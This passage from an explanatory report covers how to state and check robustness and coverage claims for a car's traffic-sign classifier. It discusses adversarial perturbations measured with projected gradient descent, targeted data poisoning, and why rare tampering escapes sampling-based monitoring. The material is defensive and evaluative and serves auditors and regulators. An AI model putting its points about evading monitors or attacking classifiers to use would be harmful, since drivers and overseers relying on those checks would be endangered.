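> For a clean photograph from the same source as our calibration photographs, with probability at least 90%, the set contains the true label for every change of length up to 0.14 that an adversary could make. This probability is averaged over draws of the clean photograph and the 999 calibration photographs, which our test cars took in Germany between September 2025 and August 2026. The adversary may know the network, the threshold, the calibration photographs and the true label, but may not choose the clean photograph or alter anything else. The guarantee requires the network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which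 we checked for the 32-bit version that the cars run. To allow for tampering, we raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.87. On 1,000 unaltered photographs, the sets contained an average of 2.4 of the 40 labels. We no longer claim this guarantee if we change the network, its numerical precision, the camera or the image processing, or if the source of clean photographs changes.

This does not exclude a case where an attacker finds a worn sign that the system already misses and mounts it at a junction.

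With measured attack resistance and no guarantee:

> In September 2026, we attacked 1,000 photographs that our test cars had taken in Germany during the previous twelve months. We used 100 steps of projected gradient descent, a full copy of the network and changes of length up to 0.14. We tried to remove the true label from each prediction set and failed on 871 photographs, which gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 89% for the share that would survive this attack. The result applies to one attack on one version of the system and does not guarantee that the same share would survive other attacks. We will repeat the test when we change the network.

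A stronger attack of the same size could still remove the true label from most sets. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), describes how researchers defeated 13 existing defences and recommended designing attacks for each new defence instead of using only well-known ones. The carmaker should therefore also state whether it adapted the attack to its own system and how much effort it put into the attack.

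### Common misstatements and their corrections

Saying "90% confident on this image" wrongly applies an average over many photographs to a single one. A procedure with 90% coverage can produce an empty set, which cannot contain the true label, or a set of all 40 labels, which must contain it. A correct statement would be "On average, our sets contain the true label for at least 90% of photographs from the calibration source. The rate for photographs like this one may be higher or lower."

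"Certified 60% secure" could refer to the certified ratio or to certified accuracy, which can differ widely for the same system. It also suggests that attacks fail 60% of the time, but neither figure measures that. Attacks may fail more often, because some uncertified photographs may be impossible to attack, or they may succeed every time if the attacker can choose the photographs. If the supplier means certified accuracy, it could write: "On 600 of 1,000 test photographs from the stated source, the label was correct and had a certificate at $\ell_2$ radius 0.14. The 95% interval is about 57% to 63%."

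A supplier who describes a system as "robust because calibrated" confuses two properties. "Calibrated" can mean either that the supplier set a conformal threshold on held-out data or that the network's probabilities match its accuracy, so that labels with a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. Neither kind of calibration limits the effect of tampering. The supplier should write: "We set our conformal threshold on unaltered photographs, and our 90% coverage figure applies only to unaltered photographs from the same source."

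An online method may come with the claim "valid under adversarial data". With the settings used earlier for adaptive conformal inference, the corrected claim is "In any sequence of 10,000 photographs, at most 1,021 sets miss the true label, provided that the system receives the correct label after each prediction. The limit applies to the total, not to any one photograph." If an attacker controls the labels the system receives, the limit applies to misses of those labels, and the sets could miss the true labels far more often.

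No short claim like "guaranteed safe against attacks" is accurate, because no method in this field covers all attacks. Cullen and colleagues list several that fall outside the usual certificates, including backdoors planted during training and theft of the model. Safety also depends on what the car does when it has no certificate. An attacker who makes it reject every sign has not broken any certificate. A supplier could write: "When the car accepts a label, no change of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.14 has altered that label, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per photograph. An attacker may still be able to make the car reject signs."

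Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a user can currently act on is the *absence* of a certificate. This seems too strong where something outside the model limits how much the input can change, but it is a good reason for the claim to state what the system does when a certificate is missing, such as slowing down or asking a person.

### What an outsider needs to check the claim

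A buyer or regulator can check most of a claim if the supplier provides the following:

| Evidence | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Held-out labelled photographs, or access to the source | Measure coverage and certified accuracy on data that the supplier did not use |
| Calibration records: the 999 photographs, labels, scores, dates and any exclusions | Recompute the threshold and check that the photographs were not in the training data |
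| Certificate code, network and numerical precision | Recompute certificates with the hardware and software that the car uses |
| Abstention rate, with and without an attack | Find out how often the car would have a label to use |
| Distribution of set sizes | Count the sets that are empty, have one label or have all 40 |
| Attack code and settings | Repeat the attack and try stronger ones |

The calibration records should show how many calibration sets the supplier tried. If the supplier draws 20 calibration sets of 999 photographs each and keeps the one with the lowest threshold, its prediction sets will be smaller, but coverage will average only about 88%. Someone who recomputed the threshold from the chosen set would find it correct and could not tell that the supplier had discarded 19 others. A supplier can avoid suspicion of doing this by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the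 calibration data with a third party before computing any scores.

An outsider can disprove a deterministic certificate by finding one image in the ball that the model labels differently. Failing to find one does not prove the certificate, so the outsider also has to check the proof or the code. A coverage claim allows some misses, so a single miss cannot disprove it, and the outsider needs a large random sample to test it.

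Smoothing certificates give slightly different results on each run because each run draws new random noise. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies vote for "stop" in the first run, a second run should rarely differ by more than about 120 votes. If an outsider repeated the test and got 8,500, that would suggest they were using a different network or a different noise distribution.

Numerical precision matters because rounding a network's weights changes the function it computes. If a supplier computes a Lipschitz certificate for a 32-bit network and then installs an 8-bit version to save time, the certificate does not apply to the 8-bit version without further proof.

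### What monitoring can and cannot reveal

Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from the fleet each month, and the carmaker raises an alarm if fewer than 870 of the 1,000 prediction sets contain the true label. If coverage is still 90%, a false alarm occurs in about one month in a thousand. If more night driving has lowered coverage to 74%, as in the earlier example, the alarm is practically certain.

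This check is much worse at finding problems in small groups. If the sets start missing every photograph in a group that makes up 1% of the total, overall coverage falls only from 90% to about 89%, so the alarm will rarely go off. The carmaker can label extra photographs from groups it has named in advance, but an attacker may target a group the carmaker has not thought of.

The carmaker can track set sizes and abstention rates for every photograph, because neither requires labels. A sudden change may indicate snow, a dirty lens or an adversary forcing rejections. But coverage may have fallen even if both measures are stable, since an attack can lower coverage without making the sets much larger.

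Rare tampering is harder still to detect. If malicious software alters one photograph in 100,000, a monthly sample of 1,000 will include an altered one only about once every eight years. The people labelling it would see a clear sign and what looks like an ordinary mistake by the system, because the change is too small to notice. A certificate does not reveal a change larger than 0.14 either, because a photograph altered by more than that can still receive one.

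To detect such changes, the carmaker needs information from outside the classifier. For example, the camera could add a cryptographic signature to each photograph, and the car's computer could check it. The check would reveal changes of any size made after signing, but not a sticker on the road sign or an attack on the camera.

Poisoned data pose a similar problem. According to NIST, poisoning that damages a model on all inputs usually shows up in standard performance metrics, but targeted poisoning, which changes predictions for only a few chosen inputs, is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. NIST suggests protecting training data with access controls and with records of its origin and integrity. The carmaker can protect its 999 calibration photographs in the same way.

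### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Providers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. They must also resist unauthorised attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, with measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples where appropriate.

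The Article therefore separates faults from attacks, much as the carmaker separates misreading from tampering. But it doesn't distinguish conformal coverage from a certificate, and it requires neither. It sets no miss rate, norm or radius, and instead gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte et al., identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research. It describes non-adversarial robustness as often concerned with data shifts. Ordinary conformal coverage does not fit that category because it assumes no shift.

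These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

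Even then, Article 15 may not bind the carmaker directly. The amended Act applies only a few of its articles to products under Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 is not one of them. Section B includes EU rules for approving motor vehicles, so vehicle legislation would have to impose requirements of this kind on the sign reader. For products under Section A, the Commission may limit Article 15 where other EU law already gives equal or better protection.

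NIST AI 100-2 describes attacks and defences and does not set legal requirements. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three main classes of defence that have proved resilient against evasion. According to the document, smoothing typically certifies only some test samples, and how many depends on the size of the perturbation, the training data and the model. That dependence is a reason to report a certified ratio together with its radius. NIST also warns that formal verification scales poorly and that all three involve trade-offs between robustness and accuracy. Conformal prediction is not among the three, so this part of the document distinguishes certified from uncertified defences but does not compare certificates with coverage.

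The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, is intended to help users select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. In the introduction, ISO/IEC (2023) explain that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires formal analysis. This distinction separates the carmaker's measured attack resistance from its certificate, but it does not separate conformal coverage from a certificate, because coverage is a statistical guarantee with a mathematical proof.

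In the standard's example, the test is whether a network's label for a car changes when someone modifies an arbitrary pixel, which measures stability rather than correctness. A formal method can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A supplier that reports all three counts gives more information than one that reports only the certified ratio. If 640 of 1,000 photographs have proofs, the ratio doesn't show whether the other 360 are known to be vulnerable or the verifier ran out of time.
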